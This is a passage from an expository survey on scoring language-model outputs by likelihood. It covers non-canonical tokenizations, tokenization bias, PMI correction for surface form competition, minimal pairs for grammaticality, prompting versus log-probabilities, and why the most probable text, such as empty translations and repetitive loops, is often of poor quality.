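The total counts no sequence twice, so it can't exceed the true value, and it only rises as the list grows. With the same number of samples, importance sampling gave a lower figure in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task, and in those cases it was certainly too low. An estimate can be right on average and still usually come out low if it depends on rare draws with large values. The new method was also up to 36.5 times faster. The 2023 figures may not be off by as much, because Pohl and colleagues tested a different q. They agree that the canonical tokenization holds most of the probability.

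### Taking the stray probability back

Training text contains only canonical tokenizations, so an ideal model would give all others zero probability. Real models always give them some, because the last step of the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of departing from the canonical tokenization is usually tiny at each step, but it adds up across steps. Geh and colleagues found that longer outputs were more likely to be non-canonical somewhere, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

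Summing over tokenizations credits the stray probability to whichever string it spells. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, treat it as a mistake and condition on the output being canonical. If Z is the probability that the model produces a canonical sequence, the corrected model is:

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \text{ is canonical} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

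The correction raises the log-probability of every canonical sequence by −log Z, so it can't make the fit to real text worse. For Llama 3.1 8B the gain was about 1.4 bits per string, which implies that Z is about 0.38, so most texts that this model generates without a prompt contain at least one non-canonical piece. This is compatible with the small gaps above, because a single non-canonical piece makes a whole text non-canonical, however long it is.

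Computing Z exactly is impractical. A cheaper, local version blocks any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the rest. The two versions performed about equally well:

| Llama 3.1 8B, bits per string | Original | Local | Global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Treebank (news text) | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

The global correction divides the probability of every canonical response to a prompt by the same Z, so it never changes which response is likelier. The local correction rescales each response's probability by a different amount and can change the order. Vieira and colleagues measured only the fit to text, so their results don't show whether a changed order would be a better guide to the right answer.

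### Do non-canonical tokenizations carry information?

The stray probability on other tokenizations is small, but it isn't random. Geh and colleagues used estimated marginal probabilities to choose answers on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 30.8% to 33.1%. The advantage appeared when they drew few samples and faded as the estimate approached the true sum, so a more accurate probability can't explain the gain. They then mixed the canonical score with a score from the other tokenizations alone, choosing the weights on separate questions, and reached 34.0%. Gains on other tests were often below one percentage point, and one small model got worse.

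Pohl and colleagues found less benefit. In most of their comparisons, choosing answers by the canonical score worked better than choosing by the non-canonical probability. With Gemma 3 27B on ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 93.4% with the canonical score and 81.1% with the non-canonical one, still far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model's preference among answers therefore mostly persists with token sequences that were absent from its training. This rules out a preference tied only to particular tokens, but the test can't distinguish knowledge from common wording, because a familiar phrase stays familiar however it is tokenized.

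Models can also process prompts in unfamiliar tokenizations. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues retokenized the prompts of 20 benchmarks at random. Among post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance on average, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Base models did much worse. They seemed to treat the prompt as misspelled text and continued it with more misspellings, even when they had interpreted the request correctly. One would expect this from a model whose likelihoods describe how a document continues.

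English is a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 24% of its performance on average, and more in languages whose words break into more tokens.

### Rare names and numbers

Tokenization has a larger effect through training. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more likely a string becomes when the tokenizer treats it as one token instead of two. Common strings are more likely anyway, so the paper compares strings on either side of the tokenizer's cutoff. A tokenizer adds tokens in ranked order and stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size, such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cutoff are about equally common, but only the earlier ones get their own token. Any sudden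 drop in log-probability at the cutoff is therefore an effect of tokenization.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability fell from −7.72 to −10.60 at the cutoff, which makes the probability about 17 times lower. In a model with 850 million parameters, the drop was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The effect shrank early in training, then grew. Lesci and colleagues tested only small models on English, so the size of the effect in today's large models is unknown.

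When the canonical tokenization of a common word holds 99.9% of the probability, ignoring the other tokenizations causes an error of at most about 0.001 nats. If the way the tokenizer splits a word shifts its score by even 1 nat, that effect is about a thousand times larger. Summing over tokenizations wouldn't remove it, because the split changed the probabilities the model learned. A rare surname that the tokenizer splits may therefore score below a common one for reasons unrelated to which person is the right answer.

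Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. This makes 999 one token and 1000 two, and the first token of 1000 is the same as the single token for 100. When Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% with no further training. They changed the numbers in the question and graded written answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the bias in likelihoods, but it shows that digit grouping can keep a model from using an ability it has.

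### Comparing languages and models

When models of different languages are compared, their ranking can depend on whether the log-likelihood is divided by tokens, bytes or characters. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) scores 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, on translations of the same sentences. Rankings by the per-token average correlated with the number of tokens (−0.93), and rankings by bits per byte, the byte-normalized score with its sign reversed, correlated with the number of bytes (−0.94). Chinese, which needs few characters and bytes, came last on both the byte and the character score. The summed log-likelihood of each sentence had no significant correlation with any measure of length. The sum works here because the translations all have the same content, while a short and a long answer to a question do not.

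For models in the same language, bits per byte is the usual choice. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, describes it as comparable across tokenizers because the byte count belongs to the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this with models that have learned nothing. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens scores:

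$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the number of bits per token. On English web text, their product, bits per byte, is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Some untrained models score better than others because their tokenizer's vocabulary already contains common strings. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove this advantage while also giving equal scores to equal predictions and its best score only to the true distribution. Bits per byte still fairly measures how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but it can't separate what the model learned from what the tokenizer contributed.

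They also show where the differences between tokenizers arise on multiple-choice questions. For a correct option c* written as the string y*, with F the event that the model gives one of the listed options, the score splits exactly:

$$-\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\log P(F \mid x) - \log P(c^* \mid F, x) - \log p(y^* \mid c^*, F, x)$$

The three terms measure how unlikely the model is to answer in the expected format, to choose the correct option, and to word it in this particular way. Only the second term concerns the choice of option. Across 49 trained models and four benchmarks, the format term accounted for most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. One model can therefore give the right answer a higher likelihood than another does without favouring it more strongly over the alternatives.

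One way to compare models' preferences among listed options is to rescale each model's probabilities so that the options sum to 1. This removes the effect of format, but token counts still affect the result. An untrained model that gives every token equal probability will assign the highest probability to the option with the fewest tokens.

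## Wording, frequency and matched comparisons

Two answers can have the same length and token count but differ in how common their wording is. An answer can also be phrased in many ways, and the score of any one phrasing accounts for only part of the answer's total probability.

### How correct wordings compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using a multiple-choice question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that doesn't see the list would be more likely to write "Bathtub" or "A bathtub". Because these unlisted answers take up probability, less is left for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" may get a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface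 form is one particular wording of an idea.

An answer's likelihood falls most when its wording is rare. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though both wordings name the same country.

The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. For the heart question in the first section, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have a combined probability of about 0.62, but a test that lists only "myocardial infarction" would count just 0.047. Most answers have too many wordings to list, but researchers who measure confidence sample answers and pool those with the same meaning.

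Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to tell when competition can't have mattered, without listing any synonyms. Let P be the total probability of the listed options, and let y₁ and y₂ be the two likeliest. Competition can't have changed the winner if

$$1 - P < p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$$

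Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has probability 0.35. All other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of them were a synonym of "puddle", the total probability for that meaning would be only 0.45.

Showing the options in the prompt raises P because it gives the model the wordings to use. With post-trained models and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions. But in two base models, prompts that put more probability on the options tended to give lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.91 on three tests. In the two strongest post-trained models, the correlations were between 0.86 and 1. The base models may have handled the longer prompts badly, but competition can't have been the main limit on their accuracy.

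### Subtracting how common the wording is

Holtzman and colleagues propose a frequency correction that requires no list of synonyms:

$$s_{\text{PMI}}(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The second term is the log-probability of the same response without the question. Subtracting it from the first term gives the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of question and response, which measures how much the question raises the response's probability. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes how Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied PMI to pairs of words in 1990. They found, for example, that "drink" had a high PMI with "coffee". A theorem about generator and validator scores gives another reason for the subtraction.

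The probability of a response without its prompt, p(y), is hard to estimate because models are trained to continue documents and give erratic probabilities to a fragment with nothing before it. Holtzman and colleagues therefore score the response after a short, neutral string that fits the task, such as "because" or "? the answer is:".

Suppose a test on the heart question lists "myocardial infarction" and "stroke". With invented values for "stroke" and for the neutral prompt, the scores are:

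| Answer | With the question | With the neutral prompt | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heart attack (not listed) | −0.56 | −7.00 | 6.44 |
| myocardial infarction | −3.06 | −9.60 | 6.54 |
| stroke | −2.30 | −6.50 | 4.20 |

The wrong answer, "stroke", has the highest raw score. After the correction, "myocardial infarction" scores highest, because the question makes that term about 690 times as likely, compared with only about 67 times for "stroke". The two correct names now score almost the same.

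Holtzman and colleagues compared the scores on 16 multiple-choice tests, without worked examples. The correction won or tied on 62.5% of them for the largest GPT-3 model and on more for most smaller models. These are some of the accuracies for the largest model:

| Test | Summed log-probability | Average per token | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
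| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings for passages) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

### Where the correction fails

The last two rows show that subtracting log p(y) can discard useful information. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them stay on topic but are strange in themselves. A strange sentence is improbable with or without the passage, so the subtraction removes this evidence that the ending is wrong. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". People write that sentence often partly because it is true, but the subtraction lowers its score for being common.

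Wiegreffe and colleagues point out a related flaw. An answer that fits many questions has a high p(y), so it gets a lower corrected score on each of them. Different questions then compete for the same answer, much as different wordings competed for the same question. They also see no reason why the correction should always pick the answer with the highest total probability across all its synonyms. In their experiments, the correction raised accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered accuracy in the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included the options. They recommend it for base models and advise against it for post-trained ones.

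It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing competition. By Bayes' rule, the corrected score can be written the other way round:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

The question is the same for every option, so ranking options by the corrected score should give the same order as ranking them by how likely they make the question. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA by reversing its sentences. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", so the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. After the reversal, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 with either cause.

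That example works well, but the accuracies are less convincing:

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Original order, raw | Original order, corrected | Reversed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| 175 billion | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

If competition caused the raw score's errors, reversing the sentences should have helped about as much as the correction did. At three of the four model sizes, it didn't help at all. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural. That may be right, but if so, the experiment can't show that competition caused the errors.

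The correction has a more basic limit as a guide to endorsement, because high PMI shows only that a response is related to the question, and a false response can be closely related. A question about broken mirrors makes "seven years of bad luck" much more likely than a neutral prompt does, so a popular misconception like this can still score higher than the true answer after the correction.

The correction remains in use alongside length normalization. *SwaFlow* (2026) tests models that generate text by gradually removing noise. It scores options in essentially the same way as the normalized contextual calibration described earlier, using only newlines as the empty prompt. Without the subtraction, the score would mostly reflect how easily the model recovers the option's tokens from noise.

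### Message and grammar in one number

One can also choose the texts so that most unwanted influences cancel, instead of correcting a score. Linguists do this with minimal pairs. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) defines a minimal pair as two sentences that differ in exactly one element, one of which breaks a grammatical rule (for example, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"). A model passes the test for that rule if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

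An old objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was grammatical but very improbable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept this and work out when a comparison of probabilities is still informative. They assume that a writer starts with a message m and then puts it into words, either according to the grammar (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

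$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express that message. They define messages finely enough that each one has a single grammatical wording. If errors are rare, a grammatical string is about as probable as its message:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

An ungrammatical string s′ that expresses the same message with d errors is less probable by a fixed amount per error:

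$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + d \log \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of different errors one could make at that point. If the two strings share a message, subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m) and leaves only the cost of the errors. If they don't, the difference also includes how much likelier one message is than the other. With (invented) values of ε = 0.01 and K = 50, one error divides the probability by 5,000. An ungrammatical sentence will then beat a grammatical one whenever its message is more than 5,000 times as likely.

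They illustrate this with the eight strings formed from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Because Earth has one moon, people have much more reason to write about a single moon than about several, and this outweighs the grammatical error. Someone who compared only those two strings might conclude that GPT-2 hasn't learned subject-verb agreement in English. A fair test would compare "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge".

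Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair will be correlated, because both depend on the same message. If only grammar mattered, all ungrammatical sentences would have about equally low log-probabilities. The correlation was strong, and it generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning.

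The likelihood gap within a pair should also be larger when people find the ungrammatical sentence much worse than the grammatical one. This was true in both English and Chinese, based on people's ratings on a seven-point scale. The link should be weaker for less closely matched pairs, and it was in English but not clearly in Chinese. Before this test, Hu and colleagues removed the least similar quarter of the pairs. One published pair matched a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

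Finally, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are pooled instead of compared in pairs. Across five versions of the score, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, while the models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of intact pairs. Both figures measure the chance that a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, so they are directly comparable, and the gap is not very large. But most of the pooled sentences came from matched pairs, so the two sets expressed similar messages. The scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences could overlap more if the texts were unrelated.

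The best two of the five scores were the average log-probability per token and a version of it that subtracts each token's general frequency before averaging. Even these left most of the overlap, because they correct for how common the words are, but not how common the whole message is.

### From grammar to truth and quality

A difference in likelihood isolates one property only if the two texts match in everything else that affects likelihood. Matching on length alone is not enough. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched eight-word sentences for pairs on which two models disagreed, then asked people which sentence they were more likely to encounter. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a log-probability of −32 and "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" −51. All ten people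 shown the pair chose the sentence about rust. The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are, but a model can favor the sentence people judge less likely by 18 nats even when both sentences are the same length.

Grammar is the easiest property to isolate because one can break a rule and leave the message almost unchanged. Truth can't be isolated this way. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same structure but different messages, so the message term no longer cancels. The comparison then measures how much more likely a writer is to make one claim than the other in that context. Truth affects this because people often try to write true things, but popular errors affect it too. People also rarely write down what everyone can see, such as that bananas are yellow, which researchers call reporting bias.

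One can at least remove the influence of wording by scoring the same text in two contexts. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, extend minimal pairs to everyday knowledge in this way. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be likelier after the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" after the right turn. Each comparison uses identical words on both sides, so length, tokenization and general frequency cancel:

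$$\log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_2) = s_{\text{PMI}}(x_1, y) - s_{\text{PMI}}(x_2, y)$$

The frequency term log p(y) appears twice on the right with opposite signs, so nobody has to estimate it.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models on 4,374 such items. The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.50 for guessing. Models did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. Word frequency and item length still helped predict which items the models got right. Common words can still make an item easier to process after their direct effect is cancelled.

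This design tests whether a text fits one situation better than another, but a user choosing between two answers has one question and two texts. Reversing the comparison, as in the example of the bar that closed at 3 AM, works for short causes and effects but would be awkward for a page of medical advice.

Quality is even harder to isolate, because two essays by different authors differ in argument, detail, tone and length, and no one can vary quality while holding the rest constant. One can insert a single mistake into a good essay and see whether the essay's likelihood falls. A fall would show that the model is sensitive to that mistake in that essay, or at least to the change in wording, but it would be little evidence of which of two unrelated essays the model rates as better.

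Researchers can also match the models instead of the texts. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes training models on the same knowledge expressed in different English phrasings or different languages. If two such models score differently on a standard test, the gap comes from the test's wording rather than what the models know.

### Likelihoods against questions

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that asking a model can be a worse way to test its knowledge of language than measuring probabilities directly. They compared direct measurement with three kinds of prompt on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

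For the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompting method compares the same two probabilities after a question that quotes the opening and asks what word is most likely to come next. A model that could perfectly report its own predictions would give the same probabilities both times. Other tests asked whether "The archer released the" should end in "arrow" or "interview", whether a sentence is good English, and which of two sentences is better.

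Direct measurement generally did at least as well as prompting. The two methods' results agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge, since answering also requires interpreting the question and producing an answer in the required form.

Later work found the same for plausibility. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and post-trained versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The more plausible sentence had the higher log-probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of sentence. When the models were asked questions instead, two of the three did no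 better than guessing on any prompt.

The third model, Mistral, shows how much depends on the wording of the question. These are its accuracies on pairs that swap two people:

| Method | Base | Post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities of the two sentences | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choosing the more plausible of two numbered sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Rating each sentence from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
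| Saying whether each sentence is plausible, yes or no (guessing gives 0.25) | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Post-training made Mistral's answers more accurate but its log-probabilities less accurate. With the right question, the post-trained model's answers were 11 points more accurate than its own log-probabilities. The same model did badly on other questions about the same sentences, so one bad answer from a small model is weak evidence about what it has learned.

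*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) uses log-probabilities to challenge a 2024 report that models understand simple English worse than people do. A typical item states who kissed whom among several people, then asks, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" Llama 2 70B (labeled as the chat version in one figure) gave the expected answer a higher log-probability than the other answer on every item. GPT-4 scored 81% when asked the questions, and people scored 85% if they could reread the statements and 73% if they couldn't.

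This result supports reading probabilities off the model, but it is weaker evidence for sequence likelihood than it first appears. Both candidates were one-word answers to a direct question, so comparing them is more like asking for a yes/no verdict than scoring two full responses. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, also got every item right when asked directly. Ivanova and colleagues found that log-probabilities beat prompts by a wider margin in small models, as one would expect if the models struggle to follow the instructions. Most of the evidence that likelihoods reveal more than questions comes from models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

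The findings also concern knowledge, which is not quite the same as endorsement. A likelihood can show that a model has learned a grammatical rule even though the model, when asked, approves a sentence that breaks it. That approval is still the model's judgment of the sentence, even though it poorly reflects what the model knows about grammar.

### Whether a judge should need a matched pair

The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to minimal pairs altogether. People can judge whether a sentence is acceptable without seeing an alternative. If a model's probabilities separate good sentences from bad only in carefully built pairs, they argue, its judgments already differ from those of humans. They also argue that if probabilities really revealed grammaticality, there should be a threshold with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below.

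Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold could exist, even for a model with perfect grammar. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. One should expect poor separation when messages vary. A fair test has to suit what the system computes, and they compare using an unsuitable one to judging a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

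The reply successfully defends minimal pairs as a way to study grammatical knowledge. But it concedes that a single likelihood can't show whether a model approves of a response, because no particular value means "acceptable" and what a likelihood means depends on what you compare it with.

A model's internal activations may still separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without matched pairs. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this in 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then used the direction from one average to the other as a probe that classifies each sentence alone. They trained the probe on examples from linguistics publications, and it succeeded on 13% of 67 grammar tests in the smallest model and 94% in the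 largest.

To check that the probe wasn't simply detecting probability, Li and Kim trained it on sentences where probability and grammaticality conflicted. The grammatical examples came from the least probable fifth of the sentences, and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify probable sentences as ungrammatical, but accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. In a separate test, the signal was absent just before the word that made a sentence ungrammatical and present at that word.

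Classifying sentences one at a time was still generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities of matched pairs. When the probe could also compare the two sentences in a pair, it was up to 13 points less accurate than probability in small models and up to 7 points more accurate in some large ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that outperformed probability both with and without pairs, and that worked on other languages after training on English.

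The direction that Li and Kim found seems to reflect other properties besides grammar, such as plausibility and factual truth. Probes trained on grammar succeeded on about 11% of tests of these other properties, compared with 56% of tests of grammar. Properties that tend to occur together are therefore a problem even for a measure that sets probability aside.

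## Why the most likely text is often poor

Besides comparing matched pairs of texts, researchers can look for the mode, the single text to which a model assigns the highest probability. The mode is often useless, although it would be the best text the model could write if likelihood measured quality. Quality here means how people rate a text or, in translation, how close it comes to a human translator's version.

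### Empty translations

A sentence has far too many possible translations to list, so for years researchers had only beam search's guess at the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it exactly. Because each added token lowers the probability, the search can drop any partial translation that already scores below a complete one, along with everything that begins that way. They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model:

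| Search method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy (likeliest token at each step) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For over half the sentences, and almost all of those longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. The system produced usable German only because beam search kept failing to find the most probable translation. With a larger and more carefully tuned model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

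Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence helped little, because the search still returned ones that were much too short. Fixing the length to that of the human translation worked much better. On the 48% of sentences where this slower search finished, the most likely translation of the right length scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. So likelihood was a decent guide to quality only among translations of the correct length.

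### Loops

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages and computed each continuation's perplexity under the same model. The paper counted a text as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
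| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

(Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%.)

One beam-search story about English-speaking unicorns ends up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Such loops sustain themselves because the probability of a phrase rises each time it occurs. A 200-token text would have a log-probability of about −503 at the perplexity of human text and −78 at the perplexity of beam-search text, so a search for probable text will select the beam-search text whenever it finds it.

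Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human writing is less predictable than a model's most likely text because people try not to state the obvious. A text in which every word is the expected one is therefore unlikely to be worth writing.

Later models also repeat themselves. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text, mostly long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for the Qwen family.

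### The likelihood trap

Empty translations and loops are extreme cases. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured quality across the whole range of likelihoods. They picked 100 short GPT-2 continuations with widely varying log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and fell above it. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap.

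A continuation can be poor whether its likelihood is very low or very high. In one example, the opening text complains about a company's phone menu. A reasonable continuation has a log-probability of −86, one that breaks down into scraps of e-mail addresses has −229, and one that repeats the complaint almost word for word has −23.

The turning point is not precise to two decimal places, because each point on the curve averages only five sentences. It was also measured for only one base model and one length of text, and preference training may move it. More importantly, under 0.5% of the model's random samples were more likely than the turning point. Likelihood and quality will therefore mostly rise together among ordinary samples, but a search for the most likely text will end up in the range where quality falls as likelihood rises.

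Excluding texts whose likelihood is above the turning point wasn't enough to make likelihood a good way to choose text. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that rejects those texts and favours the ones with a high total likelihood among the rest. It still did worse than standard methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time.

### Typical text and the biased coin

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-probability of −35.7. Any particular sequence with 70 heads has a log-probability of −61.1, which makes it about 110 billion times less likely. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences with 70 heads, so the chance of getting exactly 70 is 8.7%. The chance of getting 100 is about 3 in 10¹⁶, so anyone who saw that result would suspect a different coin.

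The quantity that describes ordinary sequences is the entropy, the average of minus the log-probability over everything the source produces:

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log q(y)\right]$$

For 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the negative log-probability of the sequence averages 61.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The most likely sequence, 100 heads, has a value of 35.7, more than six standard deviations below that average. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language. Text made of the most probable token at every step carries almost no information, and human text has a log-probability per token near the average.

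Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turn this into a claim about quality, the expected information hypothesis. It holds that text strikes people as human-like when its information content, −log q(y), falls within some distance ε of the entropy:

$$H(q) - \varepsilon \le -\log q(y) \le H(q) + \varepsilon$$

Text with much more information than expected is hard to follow, and text with much less is boring. To test this, researchers generated stories and news summaries with several decoding methods and collected ratings from five people for each of more than 3,000 examples. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 random samples and defined an interval extending one standard deviation (ε) on either side. Human-written and top-rated stories fell inside the interval more often than random samples did, and stories inside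 it had higher average ratings. The worst-rated stories tended to be far too probable. The pattern was the same after dividing by length.

That is good evidence that very probable text is often poor, but weaker evidence that quality peaks when a text's negative log-probability equals the model's entropy. Random samples match the entropy on average by definition, and many of GPT-2's are incoherent. The ratings behind the likelihood trap also suggest that raters prefer text somewhat more predictable than the average sample, up to a limit. If those continuations had 30 tokens, as in the rest of that study, the perplexities in the table above imply a log-probability of about −94 for an average GPT-2 sample and −76 for human text, while ratings kept rising until −58. This comparison is rough because it combines two experiments.

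Newer models predict fairly well how often people use unexpected words. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. Writers chose a token outside the model's top ten 18.8% of the time, and the models gave such tokens about 18% of the total probability. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, 42% of the tokens in content words fell outside the top ten, compared with only 12% of those in function words such as "the". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, found that standard decoding methods pick Qwen3's top two candidates much more often than people do.

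One sampling method applies the idea of typicality to each token, keeping only tokens whose information is near the average for that position. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that it ruled out 8.8% of human word choices, the same share as nucleus sampling, and 54.9% at a strict setting. This shows that a human text reaches its average by mixing very predictable words with surprising ones. It doesn't refute the typicality hypothesis, which is about whole texts.

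On a five-point scale, people rated beam-search text 2.00 and human text 3.26. Contrastive search, which penalizes repetition, got 2.30, though some of its settings produced text that a simple detector could barely distinguish from human writing. The detector used only predictability and variety of wording, and its scores barely correlated with the ratings (0.10). Garcés Arias and colleagues conclude that matching human text on these statistics does not guarantee quality.

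### How a flawless model can have a bad mode

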